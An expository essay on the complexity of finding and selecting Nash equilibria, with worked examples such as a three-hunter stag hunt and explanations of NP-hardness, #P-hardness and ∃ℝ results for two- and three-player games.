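# The complexity of Nash equilibria in games with three or more players, and the problem of selecting among them

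## Games, equilibria and hard problems

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several players each make a choice and each player's gain depends on everyone's choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Economists use equilibria to predict how people will behave in a model, and to test the rules of an auction or a market before using them. Both uses require finding the equilibria.

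Finding a Nash equilibrium can take a great deal of work. A game can also have many equilibria, some better for every player than others, so finding one does not settle which to expect or aim for. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem intrinsically requires, offers a way to state exactly how hard each of these questions is.

### Strategies and equilibria

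A normal-form game is a game written as a table that lists the players, their strategies, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. The players choose at the same time. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumed that they act independently, without talking beforehand or forming coalitions.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and a pure strategy is the special case in which one strategy gets all the probability. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of strategies that it gives positive probability. Under mixed strategies, a player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs over all combinations of the players' strategies, weighted by the probability of each combination.

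A Nash equilibrium is a profile (one strategy for each player, possibly mixed) in which no player can raise their payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one. The theorem holds only if mixed strategies are allowed. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whatever the two players pick, at least one would do better to switch.

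Nash's paper also contains a test that helps in finding equilibria by hand. The payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in its support. If one of those had a lower payoff than another strategy open to the player, moving probability to the better one would raise the average. So in equilibrium every pure strategy in a player's support must be a best reply to what the others are doing, and all of them must have the same payoff. Conversely, if every player's support contains only best replies, the profile is an equilibrium.

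### Three hunters

In *A Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a hunter who must stay at his post for his party to catch a stag, but who will leave to chase any hare that comes within reach. Game theorists have based a family of games on this passage. *Evolutionary games on graphs* has a version for two hunters, and *Stochastic stability in three-player games* (Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski, 2018) uses one in which all three hunters are needed to catch the stag.

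Three hunters each choose Stag or Hare. A hunter who chooses Hare always gets a payoff of 1. A hunter who chooses Stag gets 3 if all three choose it and 0 otherwise. The first, second and third hunters choose Stag with probabilities p, q and r. The second and third both choose Stag with probability qr, so the first hunter's expected payoff from Stag is 3qr. For the second hunter it is 3pr, and for the third 3pq.

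Suppose some hunter never plays Stag. Then the other two get a payoff of 0 from Stag, so both prefer Hare, and the only possible equilibrium is all Hare. This is an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to Stag alone drops from 1 to 0.

Now suppose every hunter plays Stag at least some of the time, and one of them, say the first, always does, so p = 1. Stag must then pay the first hunter at least as much as Hare, so qr is at least 1/3. If the second hunter sometimes played Hare, Stag and Hare would have to pay that hunter the same, so 3r = 1 and r = 1/3. But q would be below 1, so qr = q/3 would be below 1/3, and the first hunter would do better with Hare. So the second hunter always plays Stag, and by the same argument so does the third. This all-Stag outcome is an equilibrium because a hunter who switched to Hare would get 1 instead of 3.

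In the remaining case, all three players randomize between Stag and Hare. Each must then get the same expected payoff from both, so 3qr = 3pr = 3pq = 1. The first equality gives p = q and the second gives q = r, so 3p² = 1 and p = 1/√3, about 0.577.

The game therefore has exactly three equilibria. All Stag gives each hunter 3, for a total of 9, and All Hare gives each hunter 1. In the mixed equilibrium each hunter also gets 1 on average, because everyone sometimes plays Hare and Hare always gives 1. All three hunters choose Stag only about 19% of the time in this equilibrium. The formula that Kamiński and his co-authors derive for a common probability of playing Stag also gives 1/√3. In their example the stag is worth only 2 to each hunter, and the probability rises to 1/√2, about 0.707, because a smaller prize is worth the risk only if the others are more likely to come.

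When a game has several equilibria, players who follow different ones may not end up in an equilibrium. A hunter who plays the all-Stag part while the other two play the all-Hare part gets nothing. Nash called a game solvable if players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still end up in an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins what the other loses, always have this property. The hunters' game lacks it, and so do several of the small two-player games in the 1951 paper. One of those has an equilibrium that pays the players 1 and 2 and another that pays them 2 and 1. Nash remarked that people in empirical tests tended towards the first, but the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect this.

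### The size of a game

A game with n players and m strategies each has mⁿ combinations of strategies and n payoffs for each combination, so its table has n·mⁿ entries. The hunters' table has 24 entries. A game with three players and 100 strategies each has 3 million, and one with thirty players and two strategies each has about 32 billion.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are constants c and k such that, on every input of length N, it halts after at most cNᵏ steps. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, explains the appeal of this definition by considering faster hardware. If an algorithm's running time doubles with each unit added to the input, a computer twice as fast can handle inputs only one unit longer in the same time. If the running time grows with the square of the input length, each doubling of computer speed multiplies the length it can handle by about 1.4.

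The input for a normal-form game is its payoff table. With three players and m strategies each, the table has 3m³ entries, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the table's size is also polynomial in m. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players, so with many players such an algorithm can still be useless. For example, one can find every pure equilibrium by checking, for each cell, whether any player would gain by switching strategies. This takes fewer than m lookups per entry, so it runs in polynomial time and is quick for three players, but for thirty players with two strategies each it takes billions of lookups. This search won't find mixed equilibria, because mixed strategies form a continuum.

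### P, NP and 3-SAT

Complexity theorists distinguish search problems from decision problems. Solving a search problem means finding an object, such as an equilibrium of the hunters' game with a total payoff of at least 9. Solving the corresponding decision problem means determining whether such an equilibrium exists. Anyone who can solve the search problem can also solve the decision problem, so if the decision problem is hard, the search problem is too.

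In 3-SAT, the standard hard decision problem, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause is three literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, the clauses (x or y or not-z), (not-x or not-y or z) and (not-x or y or z) are all true when x and z are false, whatever y is. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but checking one takes a single pass through the list.

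NP is the class of decision problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate (here the assignment) that a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers assume that the reverse is false, but nobody has proved it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and did not expect to see it settled in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

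No one has proved that any NP problem is hard, so theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

A good example is the reduction from 3-SAT to a problem Roughgarden uses as an illustration. Given a list of employees and the pairs who cannot work together, the problem is to form a committee of k people who are all compatible. To turn a formula with k clauses into a committee problem, we create three employees for each clause, one per literal. Two employees are incompatible if they come from the same clause or if their literals contradict each other, like x and not-x. If an assignment satisfies the formula, we can pick from each clause an employee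 whose literal is true. These literals cannot contradict each other, so the k employees form a committee. Conversely, any committee of k has one member from each clause, and setting all its members' literals to true causes no contradiction and satisfies every clause. A fast way to form committees would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

This is in essence the construction that Cook (1971) applied to patterns in graphs in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*. The same paper proves that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, so a reduction from satisfiability to another problem shows that the other problem is at least as hard as any in NP. Cook took an arbitrary checking procedure and introduced logical variables for the machine's memory contents, state and reading position at every step of its run. He then wrote a formula that is true exactly when those variables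 describe a legitimate run ending in acceptance. The formula is satisfiable if and only if some certificate passes the check. New variables can split clauses of more than three literals. For example, (a or b or c or d) becomes (a or b or p) and (not-p or c or d), which some value of p satisfies exactly when at least one of a, b, c and d is true.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Thanks to Cook, proving that a new problem is NP-hard takes only one reduction, from 3-SAT or any other problem already known to be NP-hard. The reduction converts instances of the known problem into instances of the new one. For games, it turns a formula into a payoff table whose game has a particular kind of equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

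If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. For about 25 years many theorists worked with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT on n variables needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n·log log n/√(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with an algorithm that one of the company's Claude models had found without human input. Both algorithms are far from polynomial, and NP-hardness results still hold. Fortnow expects no version of them ever to beat the solvers that engineers already use, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards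 Optiland* (2026).

The success of those solvers points to a limit of the theory. Polynomial time is a worst-case guarantee, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most of the instances people care about are easy. Roughgarden considers this objection legitimate. One response is to study random games, but for many kinds of structured game, a random game has the structure with probability zero, so good results on random games may not carry over to the games economists study. Roughgarden prefers to identify the structure an application has and look for a fast algorithm that exploits it. The classic success is two-player zero-sum games, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.

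### Four tasks

"Computing the equilibrium" of a game can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty:

- find any equilibrium;
- find the best equilibrium, meaning the one with the highest total payoff;
- decide whether there is a second equilibrium;
- count the equilibria.

In the hunters' game, a program that returns all Hare has solved the problem of finding an equilibrium, but that outcome yields only a third of the total payoff available at all Stag. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) point out in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that this gap matters most to someone designing the rules of a game, because a game is more attractive if it has a good equilibrium that the players might be coaxed into, and less attractive if it also has a bad one.

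Finding any equilibrium differs from the other problems because Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. The answer to the yes-or-no version is always yes, so the usual kind of NP-hardness proof does not apply. The difficulty of finding an equilibrium was an open question when Conitzer and Sandholm wrote. No theorem guarantees a second equilibrium, or one with a total payoff of at least 9, so the answers to those yes-or-no questions depend on the game.

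Some games have infinitely many equilibria, so counting them needs some care. In one of Nash's examples, each player's payoff depends only on what the other does, so neither has a reason to switch and every pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium. For such games one can count connected sets of equilibria instead. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that both kinds of counting are at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. They also proved that finding the best equilibrium and detecting a second one are NP-hard. These results hold even for two players with the same set of strategies and symmetric payoffs.

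## Why finding the best equilibrium, or a second one, is NP-hard

Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness results extend Gilboa and Zemel's *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (1989), which starts from the observation that many uses of the Nash equilibrium assume somebody has computed one. A mediator who proposes an equilibrium as an agreement all the players will want to keep, or someone who recommends one in a handbook, must first find it with only the computing power of a person or a machine.

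Gilboa and Zemel studied several yes-or-no questions about a game:

- Does it have an equilibrium in which every player gets at least some amount r?
- Does it have only one equilibrium?
- Does it have an equilibrium in which the players use only the strategies on a given list?
- Does it have one in which they use every strategy on a given list?
- Does it have one in which every player uses at least, or at most, a given number of strategies?

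Finding the best equilibrium, or a second one, is NP-hard even in two-player games. Finding an equilibrium in which each player uses at most k pure strategies is NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games, although linear programming quickly finds some equilibrium of these games.

### The committee game

Gilboa and Zemel's hardness proof for the question about payoffs reduces from the problem of forming a committee of k mutually compatible employees. Roughgarden gives a slightly tidier version of their game. Two players simultaneously each name an employee and choose whether to be nice or mean. If both are nice, each gets 1 when they name different, compatible employees, 0 when the employees are incompatible, and 1 + δ when they name the same employee, where δ = 1/(2k). If they name the same employee and exactly one of them is mean, the mean player gets k and the nice one loses k. In every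 other case both get 0.

Suppose a committee exists. If both players are nice and name each of its members with probability 1/k, they agree on a name with probability 1/k, so each gets 1 + δ/k on average. A player who switches to mean and names a member gets k with probability 1/k, or 1 on average. A player who stays nice but names someone outside the committee also gets at most 1. So this is an equilibrium, and each player's expected payoff is r = 1 + δ/k.

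Now suppose that some equilibrium gives both players an expected payoff of at least r. If a player nicely named one employee with probability above (1 + δ)/k, the other would do best by being mean about that employee, and the first player would then want to stop. The players must also be nice nearly all the time, because their payoffs add up to 0 whenever either is mean. So each player must spread the nice choices over at least k employees. But a nice choice gives a player more than 1 only when both name the same employee, and for it to average 1 + δ/k the other player must name that employee nicely with probability at least 1/k. Since probabilities add up to 1, both players must use the same k employees, each with probability 1/k. If any two of these employees were incompatible, the average payoff would be less than r, so the k employees form a committee.

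To show that deciding uniqueness is NP-hard, Gilboa and Zemel gave each player one more strategy, O. A player who chooses O gets r whatever the other player does, and a player who doesn't choose O when the other does receives a large penalty. Both players choosing O is always an equilibrium, and a second one exists exactly when a committee exists. It is therefore also NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium uses only strategies from a given list, since the list can contain every strategy except O.

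By contrast, Gilboa and Zemel proved in the same paper that all their questions except the one about using few strategies are in P for correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and every player is willing to follow the recommendation. The unknowns are the probabilities of the combinations, and the equilibrium conditions are linear in them, so linear programming can answer these questions. In a Nash equilibrium the players must randomize independently, and linear inequalities cannot express that restriction.

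### A game built from a formula

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, derived most of Gilboa and Zemel's results, and several new ones, from a single construction. It turns a formula like those in 3-SAT, with n variables and clauses of any length, into a two-player game. Both players have the same strategies:

- one for each literal, so two for each variable x, written +x (x is true) and −x (x is false);
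- one for each variable;
- one for each clause;
- one default strategy, f.

The game is symmetric, so one table gives both players' payoffs. Each row below is a player's own strategy, and each column is the other player's. The number ε is positive and as small as we like.

| Own strategy | Against a literal | Against a variable or a clause | Against f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A literal | n − 1, or n − 4 against its own negation | n − 4 | 0 |
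| A variable | n, or 0 against either of its own literals | n − 4 | 0 |
| A clause | n, or 0 against a literal it contains | n − 4 | 0 |
| f | n − 1 | n − 1 | ε |

A player who randomizes over n literals, one for each variable, is in effect proposing an assignment. If both players propose the same one, each gets n − 1. Variables and clauses let a player exploit a bad proposal. Playing a variable gets a high payoff against an opponent who neglects that variable, and playing a clause gets a high payoff against an opponent whose literals leave it false. The default, f, earns n − 1 against everything except itself, so neither player will accept less than n − 1 while the other avoids f.

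For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, each player has 200 + 100 + 430 + 1 = 731 strategies, so the table has about 534,000 cells. A computer can write it out in a moment.

### An example with two variables

Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate the game with a formula that has two clauses, A = (x or not-y) and B = (not-x or y). The formula is true exactly when x and y have the same value, so it has two satisfying assignments. With n = 2, the general payoffs n, n − 1 and n − 4 become 2, 1 and −2. The row player's payoffs are as follows.

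| | x | y | +x | −x | +y | −y | A | B | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| y | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| +x | −2 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −x | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| +y | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −y | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| A | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
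| B | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| f | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ε |

Suppose the column player chooses +x and +y with probability 1/2 each, which represents setting both variables to true. The row player's expected payoff from each strategy is then the average of two entries in that strategy's row. Both +x and +y give 1, and −x and −y each give (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5. The variables x and y and the clauses A and B each give 0 half the time and 2 half the time, for an average of 1. The default also gives 1. No strategy gives more than 1, so it is an equilibrium for both players to mix +x and +y equally. The same calculation shows that mixing −x and −y equally is also an equilibrium.

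Setting x true and y false makes B false. If both players mix +x and −y equally, each gets 1. But a player who switches to B gets 2 against either one, so this isn't an equilibrium.

Some mixtures don't correspond to any assignment. A player might mix +x and −x and ignore y. The other player can then choose the variable y and get 2 every time. If both players spread their probability evenly over all four literals, they sometimes contradict each other, and each gets (1 − 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.25 on average. Either could get 1 by switching to f. If one player follows the all-true assignment while the other follows the all-false one, each gets −0.5 on average, although each is playing a strategy from some equilibrium.

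In the remaining case, both players choose the default, f. Each gets ε, and a player who switches to anything else gets 0, so this is an equilibrium. The game has exactly three equilibria in total.

### The general argument

For any n, a satisfying assignment gives an equilibrium. Suppose both players choose each of the n true literals with probability 1/n. True literals never contradict one another, so each player gets n − 1. A player who switches to the negation of a true literal gets 3 less with probability 1/n and the same otherwise. A player who switches to a variable gets 0 if the opponent chooses one of that variable's literals, which happens with probability 1/n, and n otherwise, for an average of n − 1. Because the assignment satisfies every clause, the opponent chooses a literal from any given clause with probability at least 1/n, so switching to a clause averages at most n − 1.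 Switching to the default gives n − 1, so neither player can gain by switching.

Conitzer and Sandholm then had to prove that the game has no other equilibria except the one where both play f. If one player always plays f, the other's only best reply is f. So suppose both sometimes play something else, and consider only the occasions when neither plays f. The two payoffs then add up to at most 2n − 2, and to at most n + (n − 4) = 2n − 4 if either player has chosen a variable or a clause. If variables or clauses were sometimes played on these occasions, the average total would be below 2n − 2, and at least one player would be getting less than n − 1 on average. That player would gain by switching to f, which gives n − 1 on these occasions and also does better against f. In equilibrium, therefore, nobody plays a variable or a clause, and these strategies matter only because a player could switch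 to them.

Only literals and f remain as strategies. Playing f does at least as well as any literal against literals, and strictly better against f because ε > 0. So if one player gives f any probability, the other must play f with probability 1, and then so must the first.

Finally, suppose both players use only literals. Each player must then give every variable a total probability of exactly 1/n, counting both of its literals. Otherwise some variable gets less than 1/n, and the other player could choose that variable and average more than n − 1, the highest payoff any literal gives. If one player sometimes plays a literal and the other sometimes plays its negation, both average less than n − 1 and would prefer f. Hence both players must use the same single literal for each variable, which makes their common strategy an assignment. If that assignment leaves a clause false, both players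 would switch to that clause, since it always gives n.

So the game's equilibria are the default one and those that correspond to satisfying assignments of the formula. Each hardness result follows from checking the relevant property of these equilibria.

### Reading off the consequences

The table compares the game's equilibria in the two cases, for n of at least 2 and ε below 1. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome, including a random mixture of outcomes, raises some player's payoff without lowering anyone else's. It is strong if no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together.

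| Property of the game | Formula satisfiable | Formula not satisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff in any equilibrium | 2n − 2 | 2ε |
| Highest payoff for the worse-off player | n − 1 | ε |
| Number of equilibria | 1 plus the number of satisfying assignments | 1 |
| Pareto-optimal equilibrium | exists | none |
| Strong equilibrium | exists | none |
| Equilibrium in which the first player never plays f | exists | none |
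| Most strategies a player uses in an equilibrium | n | 1 |

An algorithm that could fill in any one row of this table for an arbitrary game could also decide whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable, so each of these properties is NP-hard to determine. It is also NP-hard to determine whether the first player plays a particular strategy in some equilibrium. The first player plays +x with positive probability in some equilibrium exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment in which x is true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is as hard as satisfiability.

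Conitzer and Sandholm note in the conference version of their paper that deciding whether some equilibrium has a total payoff of at least k is NP-hard even when k is the highest total the players could reach by cooperating fully. Knowing that highest total therefore does not make it easy to tell whether any equilibrium reaches it.

The result about particular strategies also matters for practical algorithms. Several look for an equilibrium by guessing which strategies the players use and then checking the guess. Knowing in advance that a certain strategy belongs in the guess, or can be left out, would help these algorithms, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that establishing this is itself NP-hard.

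For two players, most of these questions are also in NP, which makes them NP-complete. The certificate is the pair of supports. The payoffs compared in Nash's test are linear in the other player's probabilities, so given the supports, linear programming can check whether a suitable equilibrium exists. Deciding whether a game has only one equilibrium is instead in coNP, because a second equilibrium is a short certificate that the answer is no.

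These results rule out fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP. The theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it a point in November when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

### Approximating the best equilibrium

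Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the highest total payoff in a Nash equilibrium to within any positive ratio. This holds even for symmetric two-player games, and even if the ratio may depend on the size of the game. Gilboa and Zemel had remarked that their problems might be easy if one accepted approximate answers, but this result rules that out for the total payoff unless P = NP.

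To see why, suppose that an algorithm guarantees at least a millionth of the best total payoff. Take a formula with 100 variables, and set ε to 0.00009. If the formula is satisfiable, the best equilibrium of its game has a total payoff of 198, so the algorithm must report at least 0.000198. If it is not satisfiable, the only equilibrium has a total payoff of 0.00018, and the algorithm cannot correctly report more than that. Its answer therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable. For a weaker guarantee, we would choose a smaller ε. The same argument applies to an algorithm that only estimates the best total, without producing an equilibrium.

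The same argument applies to maximizing the payoff of the worse-off player or of one chosen player, and a similar one applies to maximizing the number of strategies in use. When the formula is satisfiable, each player can use n strategies in equilibrium, compared with one in the default equilibrium. No fast algorithm can therefore guarantee a fraction of the maximum that shrinks more slowly than one over the number of strategies in the game.

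The statement about total payoffs requires games with no negative payoffs. Suppose an algorithm could guarantee some positive fraction of the best total even with negative payoffs, and it returned an equilibrium with a total of 10 in a game where the best total was higher. Subtracting 5 from every payoff of both players changes nobody's incentives, so the equilibria stay the same. The equilibrium the algorithm found now has a total of 0, while the best total is still positive. Since 0 is not a positive fraction of a positive number, the algorithm would have to return a better equilibrium on the new game. Repeating this could push it towards the best equilibrium. An approximation guarantee is therefore reasonable to ask for only when no payoffs are negative. The game built from a formula meets this condition when n is at least 4, and satisfiability remains NP-hard with that restriction. The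 two-variable example is too small and has payoffs of −2.

Because of this condition, the older constructions do not prove that approximation is hard. Gilboa and Zemel's game contains a penalty of −nk², where n is now the number of employees and k is the size of the committee. Adding nk² to every payoff removes the negative numbers. But with 10 employees and a committee of 5, an equilibrium that represents a committee then gives each player 251.004, and another equilibrium gives each player 250 whether or not there is a committee. An algorithm that returned the second equilibrium would be within half a percent of the best.

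Conitzer and Sandholm's conference version had the same problem. Its payoffs go as low as 2 − n, and if we add n − 2 to make them all nonnegative, a satisfying assignment gives each player n − 1 and the default gives n − 2. The journal version keeps these shifted payoffs except against f, where it cuts the payoff from n − 2 to ε for a player who also chooses f, and from n − 4 to 0 for a player who doesn't. The default is still an equilibrium, but its payoff is now close to zero.

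The results above concern exact equilibria. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) studies the different problem of finding good profiles in which no player can gain more than a little by deviating.

### Counting equilibria

NP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether a solution exists, where a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting such solutions. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is one of the hardest problems in #P. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

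The game built from a formula has one equilibrium for each satisfying assignment, plus the default equilibrium. Subtracting 1 from the number of equilibria therefore gives the number of satisfying assignments, so counting equilibria is #P-hard. Counting connected sets of equilibria is also #P-hard, because every equilibrium in this game is isolated.

A formula with 100 variables and one clause of three literals is true for seven-eighths of all assignments, so the resulting game has more than 10³⁰ equilibria, even though each player has only 302 strategies. The number of equilibria is easy to work out in this example, but there are too many to list.

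These problems remain hard without the finely balanced payoffs used in the proof, where a variable's payoff against an honest proposal is exactly n − 1. In *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games*, Bilò and Mavronicolas (2019) proved that the same kinds of decision problem are NP-hard for symmetric two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. They also proved that counting the equilibria of these games is #P-hard, and that telling whether the number of equilibria is odd or even is as hard as telling whether a formula has an odd or even number of satisfying assignments.

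Bilò and Mavronicolas replace the default strategy with a small game. To prove that a property is hard to detect, they choose a small game whose equilibria all lack it and combine that game with a formula. The combined game always keeps the small game's equilibria, and it has others only if the formula is satisfiable. For example, if the small game has exactly k equilibria, the combined game has at least k + 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. So deciding whether a game has more than five equilibria is as hard as deciding whether it has more than one. A further step makes the game symmetric. After that step, equilibria no longer match assignments one-to-one, but Bilò and Mavronicolas worked out formulas for the number of equilibria, from which one can still recover the number of satisfying assignments.

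### Adding a third player

Each of these results also holds for three players. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player game by adding a player who has only one strategy and always gets 0. The other two players face the same choices as before, so the equilibria are the same except that each now includes the third player's strategy, and the total payoffs don't change. If the original players had s strategies each, the new table still has s² cells, with three payoffs in each instead of two. A fast algorithm for three-player games would therefore give a fast algorithm for two-player games. Adding more players of this kind extends the results to any larger fixed number of players.

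Two of the properties require a change to the third player. If the goal is to make the worst-off player as well off as possible, a third player who always gets 0 would keep the lowest payoff from ever exceeding 0, so we give them a payoff of n instead. If we want every player to use many strategies, we give the third player many strategies that don't affect anyone's payoffs. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, similarly add players with suitable strategies and payoffs to extend results for three players to any larger number.

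They also observe that adding a dummy player can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. The dummy's payoff is the negative of the other two players' combined payoff. The total is then always 0, so the question about the best total becomes trivial, but the equilibria stay the same. Deciding whether there is more than one equilibrium is therefore NP-hard in three-player zero-sum games.

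Adding a dummy player shows that three-player games are at least as hard as two-player games, but not whether they are harder. The argument that put the two-player questions in NP fails for three players because the payoffs contain products of two players' probabilities, such as the 3qr in the hunters' game, so linear programming no longer applies. Berthelsen and Hansen report that with three or more players, many of these questions are complete for the existential theory of the reals.

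### The equilibrium everybody knows

The reduction does not show how hard it is to find just one equilibrium. In every game it produces, both players choosing f is an equilibrium, so a program could always output that equilibrium without reading the formula. Conitzer and Sandholm state this limit. The hard part is determining whether a better equilibrium exists, and knowing that both players can choose f does not help with that.

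Gilboa and Zemel gave the same warning about their own results. A different reduction probably wouldn't show that finding any equilibrium at all is NP-hard either, because of a theorem by Megiddo and Papadimitriou that *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. Suppose a reduction turned formulas into two-player games so that any equilibrium revealed either a satisfying assignment or that none exists. Then an equilibrium of an unsatisfiable formula's game would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, which anyone could check quickly. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most theorists think the two classes differ, so they need something other than NP-hardness to measure the difficulty of finding any equilibrium.

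## How a third player changes the problem

If the payoffs of a two-player game are rational numbers, the game has an equilibrium in which every probability is rational. A three-player game with rational payoffs may have no such equilibrium. Theorists therefore use a larger complexity class than NP to classify the three-player versions of the questions about equilibria.

### Fractions for two players, roots for three

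Suppose a stag takes two hunters to catch and is worth 3 to each, while a hare is worth 1. If the other hunter plays Stag with probability q, Stag has an expected payoff of 3q, which equals Hare's payoff of 1 when q = 1/3.

Larger two-player games work the same way, because the conditions in Nash's test are linear once we choose the players' supports. If these conditions have a solution, they have one at a corner of the solution set, where enough conditions hold with equality to fix every unknown. Cramer's rule then gives each unknown as a ratio of two determinants. In a game with 100 strategies per player and whole-number payoffs between 0 and 999, these determinants have at most about 400 digits.

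Requiring a total payoff of at least k adds only one more linear condition, so if any equilibrium reaches that total, then some equilibrium with fractions of this length also reaches it.

With three players, the equilibrium conditions contain products of two opponents' probabilities. In the three hunters' game, the condition was 3qr = 1, which gave a probability of 1/√3. This number is irrational, meaning it is not a ratio of whole numbers.

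The hunters also have two equilibria without randomization, but other games have only irrational ones. Nash's 1951 paper gives an example, a simplified poker game for three players. The deck has equally many high and low cards, and each hand is one card. Nash showed that all but four of the players' probabilities must be zero in equilibrium, and that the remaining four satisfy a system of algebraic equations with exactly one solution between 0 and 1. In that solution, which is the game's only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308.

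An algebraic number is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Garg, Mehta and colleagues note in *ETR-Completeness for Decision Versions of Multi-Player (Symmetric) Nash Equilibria* that algebraic numbers are enough to describe the equilibria of games with rational payoffs. In 1979 V. Bubelis proved that every real algebraic number is a player's payoff in an equilibrium of some three-player game with rational payoffs.

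Even fractions can be too long to write down. If x₁ = 1/2 and each later number is the square of the one before, then thirty squarings give 1/2^(2³⁰). This number has more than a billion binary digits, although 31 short equations define it. Reading it would take a guess-and-check procedure too long.

### The existential theory of the reals

The existential theory of the reals is the set of true statements of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ such that …", where the rest of the statement combines polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". One example is "there are real numbers x and y such that x·x = y". The class ∃ℝ contains every decision problem that reduces to deciding whether a statement of this form is true. *Beyond Bits* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes ∃ℝ as a real-number analogue of NP in which the certificate consists of real numbers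 and the checking procedure can do exact arithmetic with them.

Questions about equilibria translate easily into this form. For the three hunters, we ask for numbers p, q and r between 0 and 1 that satisfy two conditions for the first hunter:

- p = 0 or 3qr ≥ 1, so this hunter plays Stag only if it pays at least as much as Hare;
- p = 1 or 3qr ≤ 1, so this hunter plays Hare only if it pays at least as much as Stag.

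We add the same conditions for the other two hunters. To ask for an equilibrium with a total payoff of at least 9, we also require 9pqr + 3 − p − q − r ≥ 9. The only solution is p = q = r = 1. For a three-player game with m strategies per player, the statement has 3m unknowns and its length is polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Most questions about three-player equilibria are therefore in ∃ℝ.

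Boolean satisfiability can also be written as a question about real numbers. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, rewrite the formula (p or not-q or r) and (not-p or not-r) as (p = 1 or q = 0 or r = 1) and (p = 0 or r = 0). Since satisfiability is NP-complete, every problem in NP is in ∃ℝ.

A problem is ∃ℝ-hard if every problem in ∃ℝ reduces to it, and ∃ℝ-complete if it also belongs to ∃ℝ. An example from geometry is the art gallery problem of deciding whether k guards can watch every point of a room with straight walls. Theorists knew early on that this problem is NP-hard, but could not show that it is in NP because the guards' coordinates can be arbitrary real numbers. More than twenty years later, Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow proved it ∃ℝ-complete.

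### Writing equations into a game

To prove that a question about games is ∃ℝ-hard, we turn a system of equations into a game. Berthelsen and Hansen do this with a short construction based on earlier work by Hansen.

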